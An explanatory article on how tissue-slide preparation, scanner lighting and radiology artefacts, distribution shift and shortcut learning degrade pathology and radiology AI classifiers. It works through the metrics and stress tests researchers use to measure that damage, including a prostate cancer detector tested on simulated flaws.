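# How poorly prepared slides and lighting artefacts mislead image-analysis systems in pathology and radiology

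## How slides and scans are made, and where flaws enter

Image-analysis systems in pathology and radiology are programs that assess a picture of a patient's tissue or body, for example to judge whether a biopsy contains cancer or a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. Most current systems are neural networks, which learn from large collections of example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. These examples are usually of good quality. Kanwal, Khoraminia and colleagues (2024), in *Equipping computational pathology systems with artifact processing pipelines*, observed that developers had trained and tested most pathology algorithms on clean, hand-annotated data. But hospitals also produce images with folded tissue, blur, odd colours or signs that the patient moved.

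An artefact is a feature of an image that comes from how the image was prepared or recorded rather than from the patient's tissue or disease. Some artefacts hide what is beneath them. Others look like disease, so pathologists and radiologists were cataloguing them long before anyone trained a neural network on their images.

### From tissue to digital slide

Making a slide takes about seven steps, and much of the work is still done by hand. *Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "standardized but manual laboratory craftsmanship".

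Surgeons can damage tissue while removing it. Forceps or a blunt scalpel compress the tissue and squeeze chromatin, the material that carries the DNA, out of the nuclei. Inflammatory and tumour cells are the most affected, according to Chatterjee (2014), in *Artefacts in histopathology*. The heat of an electric scalpel leaves the edge of the sample torn and coagulated, with stretched nuclei. *Basic Principles of Skin Biopsy Optimization in Dermatopathology* warns that these heat-altered nuclei can look like a tumour.

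The laboratory then fixes the tissue in a formaldehyde solution, which links proteins together and stops decay. If fixation is late or incomplete, cells shrink, their contents clump and their nuclei lose fine detail. Even good fixation alters the tissue. Chatterjee reports 33% shrinkage in tissue fixed in formaldehyde and embedded in paraffin, so the "normal" size of a nucleus on a slide depends partly on how the tissue was prepared.

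Next, a pathologist selects the pieces worth examining and may ink their edges, and the ink stays visible on the finished slide. A machine replaces the water in the tissue with alcohol, then xylene, then paraffin wax, and a technician sets the piece in a wax block. If the tissue is set at the wrong angle, the blade later cuts through it obliquely and a healthy lining looks thickened. Sponges that hold small samples in place can leave triangular holes in them. Fragments of another specimen can also contaminate the sample, which pathologists nickname "cutting board metastasis".

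A microtome, a precision slicer, then cuts sections 2 to 5 micrometres thick. In thick sections nuclei overlap and detail disappears; very thin ones may fall apart. A dull or vibrating blade leaves parallel bands like a Venetian blind, and a nick in the blade tears lines through the tissue. The technician floats each section on water before lifting it onto glass. Sections wrinkle at this stage, and a wrinkle that does not flatten out becomes a fold, a dark strip where two layers of tissue overlap. Scraps of earlier sections left in the water can also end up on the slide.

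Unstained tissue is almost transparent. The standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H and E), colours nuclei blue-purple and nearly everything else pink. Its strength varies between laboratories and from day to day within the same one. Dammak and colleagues write that automated staining machines reduce this variation but don't remove it. A weak stain gives a washed-out image, and a strong stain gives a dark image with little internal detail. Undissolved dye leaves coloured specks or crystals.

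A thin glass coverslip goes on last, glued down with a clear medium. Air trapped under it forms round bubbles, and tissue that sticks out beyond the glass looks dark and blurred. Schömig-Markiefka, Pryalukhin and colleagues (2021) collected flaws found on everyday slides for an experiment on a prostate cancer detector, reported in *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology*. The flaws were dark spots from dust and scratches, synthetic threads, stray squamous cells (flat surface cells) lying on top of the tissue, and greasy fingerprints, which show up as small transparent drops.

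Finally, a scanner photographs the slide in tiles or strips, and software joins them into a whole-slide image. One image can exceed 100,000 pixels on each side and 10 gigabytes. Joining the tiles can leave visible seams or cut a cell in two. Parts of the image can also be blurred, because focusing takes time and scanners may not focus on every spot. The scanner in *An Automated Blur Detection Method for Histological Whole Slide Imaging* needed an estimated 2.8 seconds per focusing point, so it measured the height of the tissue at a limited number of places and extrapolated the rest. Tissue that lies higher or lower than the estimate is blurred. The scanner then usually compresses the file in JPEG format, which discards fine detail and, at high compression, leaves blocky patterns.

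### X-ray, CT and MRI

Flaws in radiology images come from the patient, the physics and the machine, since there is no slide to prepare. An ordinary X-ray is a shadow picture in which bone stands out from lung because it absorbs more of the beam. In computed tomography (CT), the X-ray source circles the patient and a computer reconstructs cross-sections from the measurements. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses a strong magnet and radio pulses instead of X-rays.

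Movement blurs all three, but MRI is especially vulnerable because a single sequence of measurements often takes minutes. In *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, sequences with movement artefacts lasted 210 seconds on average, compared with 175 seconds for those without. An MRI scanner also records spatial frequencies rather than individual points. Each frequency contributes to the whole image, so one turn of the head can leave marks far from anything that moved. The appearance of these marks depends on the order of measurement. *An Exploration of Motion‐Sampling Interactions in 3D MRI for Neuroimaging* reports ghosts (faint, displaced copies of the anatomy) in 9 of 10 images sampled along a regular grid, and streaks in all 10 images sampled along spokes.

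Metal causes conspicuous flaws in CT images. An implant absorbs so much of the beam that too few X-rays reach the detector behind it, and the reconstructed image fills with bright and dark streaks. A related effect, beam hardening, occurs because an X-ray beam contains a mixture of energies. The body absorbs the lower-energy rays more readily, so the beam becomes more penetrating on average as it passes through. *Image Quality Standardization in Radiomics* (Felicetti, Lamonaca and colleagues, 2026) describes how this produces streaks near dense objects and "cupping", a false gradient across tissue that should look uniform.

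Noise is random grain in the image. If a detector element receives N X-ray photons on average, the count fluctuates by about √N. The relative noise is therefore 1/√N, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles it. Large patients absorb more of the beam, which makes their images noisier at the same setting.

### What "lighting" means in each field

In microscopy, lighting means the light from a lamp that shines through the slide. The lamp can be too bright or too dim, or it can light the field unevenly, usually leaving the edges darker than the centre. When a scanner joins unevenly lit tiles into one image, the slide takes on a mosaic pattern, as *Automatic optimization of flat-field corrections by evaluation and enhancement (EVEN)* explains. The white balance setting determines which colour the camera treats as white, and a mismatch with the lamp tints the whole image. Florida State University's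 *Microscopy Primer* shows an H and E section of an earthworm with a green cast over both the stains and the empty background.

A microscope user can correct the light quickly. A scanner operator, however, may notice a lighting problem only after the scans are complete, according to *Using digital pathology to standardize and automate histological evaluations of environmental samples*. Some laboratories also depart from the scanner's factory calibration. For one of the six image sets that Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues used, the operator had set the scanner's brightness and contrast by eye.

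Radiology has no lamp, but several things do a similar job. The closest is exposure, the amount of radiation that reaches the detector. On old photographic film, too much exposure gave a dark picture. Digital systems adjust the brightness automatically, so an underexposed X-ray looks grainy instead of pale and an overexposed one may look perfectly fine. Manufacturers therefore report an exposure index alongside the image, and a deviation index that compares it with a target:

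deviation index = 10 × log₁₀(exposure index ÷ target)

A deviation index of +3 means about twice the target exposure, and −3 means about half. In practice, the index can vary with the preset used. *Exposure index in digital radiography and its dependence on acquisition parameters* (Tsalafoutas, AlKhazzam and Kharita, 2026) reports deviation indices from 1.9 to 4.1 for the chest of the same dummy, X-rayed on one machine with its various chest and rib presets.

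Some X-rays change direction inside the body and hit the detector in the wrong place. This scatter adds a haze that lowers contrast. A grid in front of the detector blocks much of it but sometimes leaves faint lines on the image.

A CT image holds far more distinct values than a screen has greys, so after the scan, display windowing spreads a chosen range of values from black to white. *Cardiac CT blooming artifacts* shows calcium deposits in heart arteries at two settings. One window is 900 units wide and centred on 200, so everything above 650 is pure white. The other is 1,600 wide and centred on 400, so white begins at 1,200. In the narrower window, the half-bright rim of a deposit can also turn white, which makes the deposit look bigger. A system that receives the displayed picture instead of the original values can therefore get different inputs from the same scan.

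MRI images have a bias field, a gradual change in brightness across the image that arises because the scanner's coils do not send and receive radio signals evenly. The observed brightness is the true brightness multiplied by a smoothly varying factor. If that factor is 1.2 near the coil and 0.9 further away, identical tissue looks a third brighter near the coil.

Glare is the most ordinary of these flaws. When a clinician uses a phone to photograph a film on a light box or a scan on a monitor, the photo may have reflections, a bright patch in the middle and a skewed outline.

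### How the systems work

A whole-slide image is too large for most networks to process at once, so software cuts it into patches, and a patch classifier classifies each one separately. The prostate system that Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues tested sorts patches of 300 by 300 pixels, about 150 micrometres across, into glandular tissue, other benign tissue and tumour. Its convolutional network, trained on some 1.5 million patches, slides small filters over the image to detect edges and colours, then combines them into larger patterns. X-rays are small enough for a similar network to process whole, usually after shrinking.

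Labelling patches is slow work, and a hospital's records normally give one diagnosis per slide or patient. A slide model learns from that single label. One network turns each patch into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises its appearance. A second, small network gives each patch a weight, and the model adds up the weighted vectors:

slide vector = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

Here h is a patch's feature vector and a is its weight. Engineers call this weighted averaging of patches attention pooling. A final layer turns the resulting slide vector into a score. In a good model, a few tumour patches carry most of the weight. Because the weights are positive and sum to one, giving more weight to a fold or pen mark leaves less for the tissue.

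The feature vectors increasingly come from a pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many slides, mostly without diagnoses. Pretraining uses artificial tasks, such as matching two altered views of the same patch. A hospital or research group then leaves the network unchanged and trains only a small classifier on top, which may need just a few hundred labelled cases. That classifier can also use whatever the vectors encode about stain or scanner.

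A vision-language model takes an image and a written question, and answers in text. An image network converts the picture into vectors, a connecting layer translates them into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model writes the reply. Dammak and colleagues name PathChat and SlideChat as examples for pathology. General-purpose chatbots that accept images work in much the same way. The reply may be a plain "yes" with no numerical score, which makes such a system harder to tune than the other types.

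### Measuring right and wrong answers

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system reports disease. That threshold is the operating point. Suppose a system reads 1,000 cases, 100 of them with disease, and gives these results:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| System reports disease | 90 | 90 |
| System reports no disease | 10 | 810 |
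| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. A higher threshold lowers sensitivity but raises specificity. The system might then catch only 80 of the diseased cases but raise 27 false alarms instead of 90, for a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%.

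The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. Pairing each of the 100 diseased cases with each of the 900 healthy ones gives 90,000 pairs, and the AUC is the share in which the diseased case has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it can fail to reveal a serious problem. If a new scanner added the same amount to every score, the AUC would not change, but a fixed threshold would flag more people, including healthy ones.

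Pathology papers often report the F1 score as well. It combines sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, with precision, the share of positive reports that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the table, precision is 90 of 180, or 50%, and F1 is about 0.64. It also matters whether the results count patches or patients. A system can misjudge many patches and still get the patient right, or get the patient wrong by misjudging the one patch that held the tumour.

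### What an expert can do with a flawed image

Recognising an artefact largely means looking for the changes that should accompany real disease. *Artifacts in Histopathology* (2025), a training module on animal tissue from the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), gives the example of crushed liver cells, which turn deep pink and resemble dead ones. The clues are a dent in the surface and the absence of the inflammation and swelling that real cell death would cause. Focus also helps, because dirt on the coverslip is blurred when the tissue is sharp, and Chatterjee points out that pollen grains, which can be mistaken for a fungus, lie outside the plane of the section. A stray fragment may differ in thickness or colour from the tissue around it.

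Once a pathologist has identified the flaw, the simplest response is to ignore that area and read the rest. At a microscope the pathologist can also refocus. This is not possible with a scan made at a single focal depth, where zooming in only enlarges the blur. The laboratory can rescan the slide, replace the coverslip or cut a new section from the block. *GrandQC adaptation as an artificial intelligence tool for quantitative artifact detection* (Borrecho, Nina and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory in Coimbra, Portugal, where staff check every glass slide before scanning but leave it to the pathologist to request a repeat scan.

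Radiologists have similar options. Movement during a chest CT scan can look like a torn aorta, and *Acute Traumatic Aortic Injury* advises checking thin slices and other viewing planes to see whether the apparent tear is continuous. If doubt remains, the radiologist can repeat the scan with the exposure timed to the heartbeat. Often the radiologist reads the poor image anyway and, as Felicetti and colleagues note, records its quality in the report.

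These fixes do not always work. A new section from the same block will not undo crushing or burns from the operating room, and a small biopsy may be all the tissue there is. Software usually has even fewer options. Dammak and colleagues point out that an algorithm typically works on the image it receives and cannot request a better sample, unless its designers add a separate check that rejects bad images.

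## The kinds of distribution shift and how each changes the output

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Poorly prepared images are one cause, but a hospital may also have older patients, more disease or different labelling rules. These shifts can be hard to tell apart, but they need different remedies.

### What can differ between training and use

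X denotes the image and Y the diagnosis. Their joint distribution, P(X, Y), gives the probability of every combination of the two. A classifier learns from examples to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of each diagnosis given the image. If the joint distribution at a new hospital differs from the one in training, a shift has occurred, but the difference alone is not enough to identify the cause.

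Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, therefore added a third variable, Z, for the patient's true anatomy. Nobody observes Z directly, and the image is an imperfect measurement of it. When a disease alters the body and the body determines the image, the joint distribution splits into three factors:

P(X, Y, Z) = P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z)

P(Y) is how common the disease is, P(Z | Y) is how the disease appears in the body, and P(X | Z) is how the body appears in the image. In an acquisition shift, only P(X | Z) changes, so the patients and their diseases are the same but the images look different. Castro and colleagues give differences in scanner, resolution, contrast and protocol as examples. Differences in how glass slides are fixed, cut and stained are also acquisition shifts.

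This formula suits labels that do not depend on the image, such as a biopsy result paired with a photograph of the skin. Other labels are made from the image. When a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, the image causes the label, because editing the scan beforehand would have changed the outline. This matters for artefacts because a blurred slide cannot alter a blood test, but it can mislead the pathologist who labels the slide as well as the network.

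Castro and colleagues name five shifts in all:

| Shift | What changes | Example | Effect on an unchanged system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | P(X \| Z) | New scanner, weaker stain | The same patient can get a different score |
| Population | P(Z) | Older patients | The mix of images changes |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | Move from a specialist clinic to screening | The share of positive reports that are correct changes |
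| Manifestation | P(Z \| Y) | Disease caught at an earlier stage | Diseased cases may score lower |
| Annotation | P(Y \| X) | Stricter grading rules | Scores stay the same, but measured accuracy changes |

Several kinds of shift can happen at once. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a team trains a prostate cancer system on high-resolution scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of younger men, and then uses it on ordinary patients scanned on 1.5-tesla machines, so both the images and the patients have changed. Worse, the system may have learned that image quality predicts cancer.

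An acquisition shift can also occur without any change at the hospital. Castro and colleagues note that discarding noisy or low-contrast scans before training has much the same effect as changing equipment. Training only on clean slides therefore creates a shift that appears as soon as the system is used on a laboratory's ordinary slides. The relation between image and diagnosis may be the same as before, but the training set contained no folded slides from which the system could learn it.

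In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of a drop in performance comes from the images and how much from the labels, using a network that outlines multiple sclerosis lesions on MRI. Their data came from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven annotators. They reweighted the training cases to estimate the effect of changing one factor at a time, then averaged over the possible orders of change. When they tested the network against a different annotator, labelling accounted for a 7.4% change in the Dice score (a measure of overlap between two outlines) and image acquisition for 1.6%. When they tested it on a different centre, acquisition accounted for 6.5% and labelling for 2.6%. This pattern is to be expected, but the standard deviations were as large as the effects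 or larger, and the method requires the analyst to know the causal structure beforehand.

That requirement is hard to meet. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) points out that opposing causal accounts can fit the same dataset equally well. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 82 studies that use causal reasoning to carry models between settings, and concludes that it is still unclear when researchers can reliably identify the stable relationships if imaging, labelling and disease patterns all change together.

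### Four ways an artefact acts

"Acquisition shift" covers both a speck of dust and a new scanner, which change an image in quite different ways. A useful benchmark is the ideal observer, a hypothetical reader who knows the images' statistics perfectly and makes the best possible use of every pixel. Some artefacts would not reduce this reader's accuracy at all, while others would prevent even this reader from interpreting the image correctly.

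Blur removes information. It weakens fine detail, and the camera adds noise on top. Suppose a fine pattern has a strength of 10 against noise of 1, and blur cuts the pattern to 0.5. Sharpening by a factor of 20 brings the pattern back to 10 but raises the noise to 20. A theorem called the data processing inequality puts this generally. In the notation of Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, if M is any processed version of the image X, then

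I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. No processing of a blurred image can add information about the diagnosis. *A signal detection model for quantifying over-regularization in non-linear image reconstruction* (2020) gives a numerical example of such a ceiling. In its simulation, the ideal observer could pick the measurements containing a signal out of a pair 86.57% of the time, and no method of turning those measurements into an image could beat that.

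Dust and threads hide information only in the area beneath them, but if they are opaque, they hide all of it. An ideal observer would ignore the covered pixels and read the rest. It would lose little if a tumour extends well beyond the thread, and a great deal if the thread hides the whole tumour. Cleaning the glass and scanning it again would produce a new measurement rather than repair the old one.

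Foreign tissue adds misleading content, but the patient's own tissue may still be perfectly visible beside it. An ideal observer could then discount the stray fragment using the same clues as a pathologist. If the fragment matched the section in every respect, the image would be consistent with the fragment being either foreign or the patient's own, and even an ideal observer could only give the probability of each. A slide model that gives the fragment a large attention weight, by contrast, may be failing to use evidence that is present in the image.

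A change in stain, brightness or scanner shifts all images in the same way. If a lamp makes every pixel 20% brighter, dividing by 1.2 restores the original exactly, so an ideal observer loses nothing. Information is lost when different values become the same. In the narrower CT window described earlier, everything above 650 becomes pure white, so no later adjustment can separate 700 from 900. A very weak stain may also be lost in the camera's noise, and then it acts more like blur.

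Image processing can still be worthwhile because real readers fall short of the ideal observer. Lu and colleagues measure the information that a specified type of reader can use, which processing can increase. *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods* (2023) makes the same distinction for scans of blood flow in the heart, where removing noise cannot help an ideal observer but might help a human one. How much a change harms a network's performance therefore need not match how much information it removes. For example, a brightness change that an ideal observer could reverse with one division may still alter a network's scores enough to cause errors.

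### The same AUC with different errors

An invented example shows how much can go wrong at a fixed threshold. The scores of healthy cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0, those of diseased cases follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The system reports disease above 1.645, a value that 5% of healthy cases exceed. Now change the scores in three ways:

| Invented situation | False alarms among healthy | Sensitivity | AUC |
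|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 5% | 64% | 0.92 |
| New scanner adds 0.3 to every score | 8.9% | 74% | 0.92 |
| New scanner subtracts 0.3 from every score | 2.6% | 52% | 0.92 |
| Blur lowers the diseased mean to 1.5 | 5% | 44% | 0.86 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn diseased case scores higher than a randomly drawn healthy one. The diseased score minus the healthy score is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Adding 0.3 to both scores does not change their difference, so the AUC stays at 0.92. Blur reduces the mean difference to 1.5, so the AUC falls to Φ(1.5/√2) = 0.86.

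Among 10,000 people of whom 50 have the disease, adding 0.3 would result in about 390 more false alarms and five more detected cases. Subtracting 0.3 would result in about six more missed cases. Anyone who monitored only the AUC would notice neither change. If only half of the scans came from the scanner that adds 0.3, with the same mix of patients, the pooled AUC would fall only from 0.921 to 0.919.

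In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) found that the AUC held up on new equipment or stains but the balance of errors at the old threshold changed, for both breast X-rays and tissue patches. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which two networks trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were tested on images from other hospitals. On the public CheXpert collection, the average AUC of one network fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. Yet its sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) dropped from 42.4% to 0.8%, even though the AUC for oedema was still above 0.82. For some other findings, sensitivity rose. The collections differ in patients and labels as well as equipment, so these results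 are evidence that thresholds transfer poorly between collections, but they don't isolate the effect of acquisition shift.

A hospital without confirmed diagnoses might watch the share of cases its system flags, but that share can rise because the scanner changed or because more patients are ill. In the invented example, where 10% of patients have the disease, the system flags 10.9% of all patients with the old scanner and 15.5% with the new one, which adds 0.3 to each score. The flagged share would also be 15.5% if the scanner stayed the same and the disease rate rose to about 18%. Staff who mistook this real rise in disease for a scanner effect and raised the threshold until the share returned to 10.9% would cut sensitivity from 64% to about 50%.

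*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) explains that models need recalibration after a real change in prevalence, meaning that someone must adjust their stated probabilities to match the actual frequency of disease. In the invented example, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged, 59% of positive reports are correct when 10% of patients are ill, but only 11% are correct when 1% are ill.

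Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared both image features and the system's outputs to tell the two causes apart. Comparing outputs was better for detecting changes in prevalence. With 250 examinations, comparing outputs detected 25% of changes in the mix of mammography scanners, while comparing image features detected at least 80% with every feature extractor tested except a network with random weights.

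### Shortcut learning and chest drains

A system can also fail on a perfect image because it learned the wrong cue. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision rule a shortcut if it works on test data that resembles the training data but fails when conditions change. They describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the film. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the classifier made reasonably good predictions while learning little about pneumonia. Pathology networks can pick up similar signs of a slide's origin from its stain and scanner.

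The best-documented medical case concerns pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. As *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains, popular public datasets include many images taken after treatment, so a network can score well by finding the tube. The drain is a sign of treatment rather than an imaging artefact, but a scanner's noise pattern or a laboratory's stain could serve as a cue in the same way. The paper also mentions heart monitor cables as a cue for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

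In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist reviewed the errors of a network trained on the NIH dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network performed worst on untreated cases, where it could have been most useful because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

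Later work has found the same pattern. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports it in the NIH and CheXpert datasets. In one comparison, the AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that had learned to match X-rays with text. Five did better on pneumothorax when drains were present, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted measure of precision and sensitivity. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, showed no such gap, but this doesn't indicate robustness because its AUC for pneumothorax on another dataset was only 0.45.

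A gap in AUC does not by itself prove that a network uses the drain, because cases that need a drain might be more obvious. Two further findings make that explanation less likely. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a network was more confident of pneumothorax when a drain was present, even in patients without the condition. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, changed the training and observed the effect. After a clinician warned an AI coding agent about drains, the agent built a drain detector, balanced the training cases and penalised the network for encoding whether a drain was present.

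Before the change, 40% of false alarms were on images with drains, compared with the 16% expected if drains played no role. Afterwards the share was 19%. After adjustment for other factors, the correlation between the network's pneumothorax predictions and the presence of drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. On images without drains, the AUC rose in all five test collections, for example from 0.701 to 0.898 on X-rays from Nagoya, Japan. The size of these gains suggests that relying on drains had made the network less accurate, although some of the improvement may come from other changes the agent made to training.

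The size of the problem varies between models, and poor labels make it harder to measure. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained simple classifiers on the image features of MedCLIP, one of the models that Sourget and colleagues had tested. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the original study. But software had produced the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax, and when the researchers checked five of these images, they found drains in three that were marked as drain-free.

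Pedersen and colleagues also placed classifiers at 17 depths in the network to see where the network's confidence grew. Images with and without drains separated only in the later layers, as they had in earlier experiments with small artificial marks. Differences between X-ray machines seemed to appear earlier, as diffuse noise had in those experiments. The evidence on machines is limited, however, because the test set held only four pneumothorax cases from one of the two manufacturers, and that manufacturer's images also had a letter "R" in the corner.

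### Why held-out images from the same source cannot reveal the problem

Developers normally set aside some of their images at random and test the finished system on them. This test can reveal that a network has memorised its training examples, but it cannot reveal a shortcut, because a random split puts the same coincidences in the training and test images.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could therefore tell them apart by shape, number of white pixels or position, and any of these rules would also work on held-out pictures made in the same way. The network they trained had learned position, so its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes.

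Suppose that in a dataset, 90% of patients with pneumothorax have a drain and 5% of the others do. A rule that diagnoses pneumothorax whenever a drain is visible would have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on held-out images, but its sensitivity for untreated patients would be zero. Adding a million images from the same source would make the 90% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't reveal the failure on untreated patients unless someone reported their results separately. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such held-out results "falsely reassuring".

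The same holds for artefacts and thresholds. If developers removed blurred slides before splitting the collection, the held-out set contains none. If every image came from one scanner, a threshold that suits the training set will also suit the held-out set, and the shift of 0.3 in the earlier example will not appear. Jones and Glocker note that even a model with no errors on its own dataset would reproduce that dataset's bias, and would still score perfectly on an identically distributed validation set.

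## Pathology experiments with simulated artefacts

Researchers can test how a system handles flaws missing from its training images by simulating them. They take images with a known diagnosis, add the flaws by computer and run the system on both versions. The tissue and the diagnosis stay the same, so any change in the output must come from the added flaws. The effect of flaws is harder to isolate when comparing good and bad slides from a hospital archive, because the bad slides may also come from different patients or smaller biopsies.

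### Severity curves and measures of damage

Researchers usually repeat the test with the flaw at several numbered severity levels and plot performance against the level. Kagiyama, Nagasaka and colleagues (2026) did this with blur in *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis*. Their networks classified single cells in images of 40 by 40 pixels, taken from 303 colorectal cancer specimens. They blurred each image with a Gaussian filter, which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The filter's width, sigma, doubled at each level, from 0.1 to 1.6 pixels.

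One of the networks was UNI, a pathology foundation model whose last block the researchers had retrained for the task. Its F1 score, averaged over the cell types, was 0.78 on sharp images and barely changed at the two mildest levels. It fell by 0.014 at a sigma of 0.4, by 0.104 at 0.8 and by 0.311 at 1.6. A test at a single mild level would therefore have made UNI look safe.

Two simple measures describe the damage at a given level. If P₀ is the performance on unaltered images and Pₛ the performance at severity level s, then

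absolute drop = P₀ − Pₛ

relative drop = (P₀ − Pₛ) ÷ P₀

These can rank the same networks differently. At the strongest blur, three of the networks that Kagiyama and colleagues tested gave these results:

| Network | F1, sharp | F1, blurred | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, a small convolutional network | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 21% |
| CustomViT, a small network designed for tiny images | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 37% |
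| UNI, a foundation model | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 40% |

CustomViT has the largest absolute drop and UNI the largest relative drop. ResNet looks the most robust on both measures, but it started from a lower score and is still the worst of the three on blurred images. A drop is therefore not very informative without the starting score.

Averaging over several kinds of flaw raises another problem, because level 3 blur may be much harder to cope with than level 3 noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a solution in 2019 for classifiers of everyday photographs. They divide a model's errors by those of a fixed reference network on the same altered images:

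CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) ÷ (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at five severity levels of one flaw, and R₁ to R₅ are the reference network's. The mean corruption error is the average CE over all the flaws (15 in the original benchmark). Suppose a model's error rates under blur are 10, 12, 16, 24 and 38%, which add up to 100, and the reference network's add up to 200. The model's CE for blur is then 100/200, or 0.5. If its CE for noise is 0.9, its mean corruption error over the two flaws is 0.7.

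A model can get a low mean corruption error just by being accurate on clean images. A relative version corrects for this by subtracting each network's clean error rate from its error rate at every level. If the clean error rates in the example are 8% for the model and 15% for the reference, the relative figure for blur is (100 − 40) ÷ (200 − 75) = 0.48.

Neither version suits medicine perfectly. Both give a missed tumour the same weight as a false alarm, and a rare flaw the same weight as one that occurs every day in a laboratory.

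### A stress test of a prostate cancer detector

In 2021, Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues applied the method to the prostate patch classifier described earlier. They assembled six datasets of 120,000 patches each: 50,000 of tumour, 50,000 of benign glands and 20,000 of other benign tissue such as muscle and fat. One dataset came from the network's own training slides and served as a control. Three others came from a single set of 51 slides, digitised on three different scanners.

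The researchers then applied twelve manipulations to every patch, one at a time. Nine imitated artefacts: blur, stretching, changes in brightness, contrast and stain, and the addition of dark spots, threads, squamous cells or oily fingerprints. They cut the added objects out of real slides and pasted them over the tissue. The other three manipulations were JPEG compression, flipping and rotation.

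All twelve reduced accuracy. F1 for tumour detection started at 1.0 in every dataset, for a reason that matters later, and fell as follows:

| Manipulation | F1 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Flip | Above 0.98 |
| Random rotation | Above 0.976 |
| Drop of oil from a fingerprint | Below 0.98 |
| Stretching | 0.959 to 0.980 |
| JPEG compression, down to a quality setting of 15 | Above 0.95 |
| One thread | As low as 0.92 |

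If every error were a missed tumour, an F1 of 0.92 would mean that the network missed about 15% of the tumour patches. Dust did more harm as the spots became larger and more numerous, and stray squamous cells did more harm as their number increased. F1 stayed high as compression increased until the quality setting fell below 15, when it dropped sharply. Scanners commonly use a setting of 80.

The blur result attracted the most concern. With a filter three pixels wide, which mixes each pixel only with its immediate neighbours, the network missed 2,476 of 50,000 tumour patches (4.95%). The paper states that pathologists still found this level tolerable, though it describes no formal reading test. It also reports errors at a milder level, with a filter one pixel wide, which should change nothing because it replaces each pixel with itself. Either some other step caused those errors or the software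 applied a different blur from the one described, in which case the true strength of the three-pixel blur is also uncertain.

Blur mostly caused missed tumours, which are harder to catch than false alarms. A pathologist will normally look at an area the software has marked as cancer, but may never look at one it left unmarked. These misses are silent failures, meaning that the software gives a wrong output without warning that the image was unsuitable.

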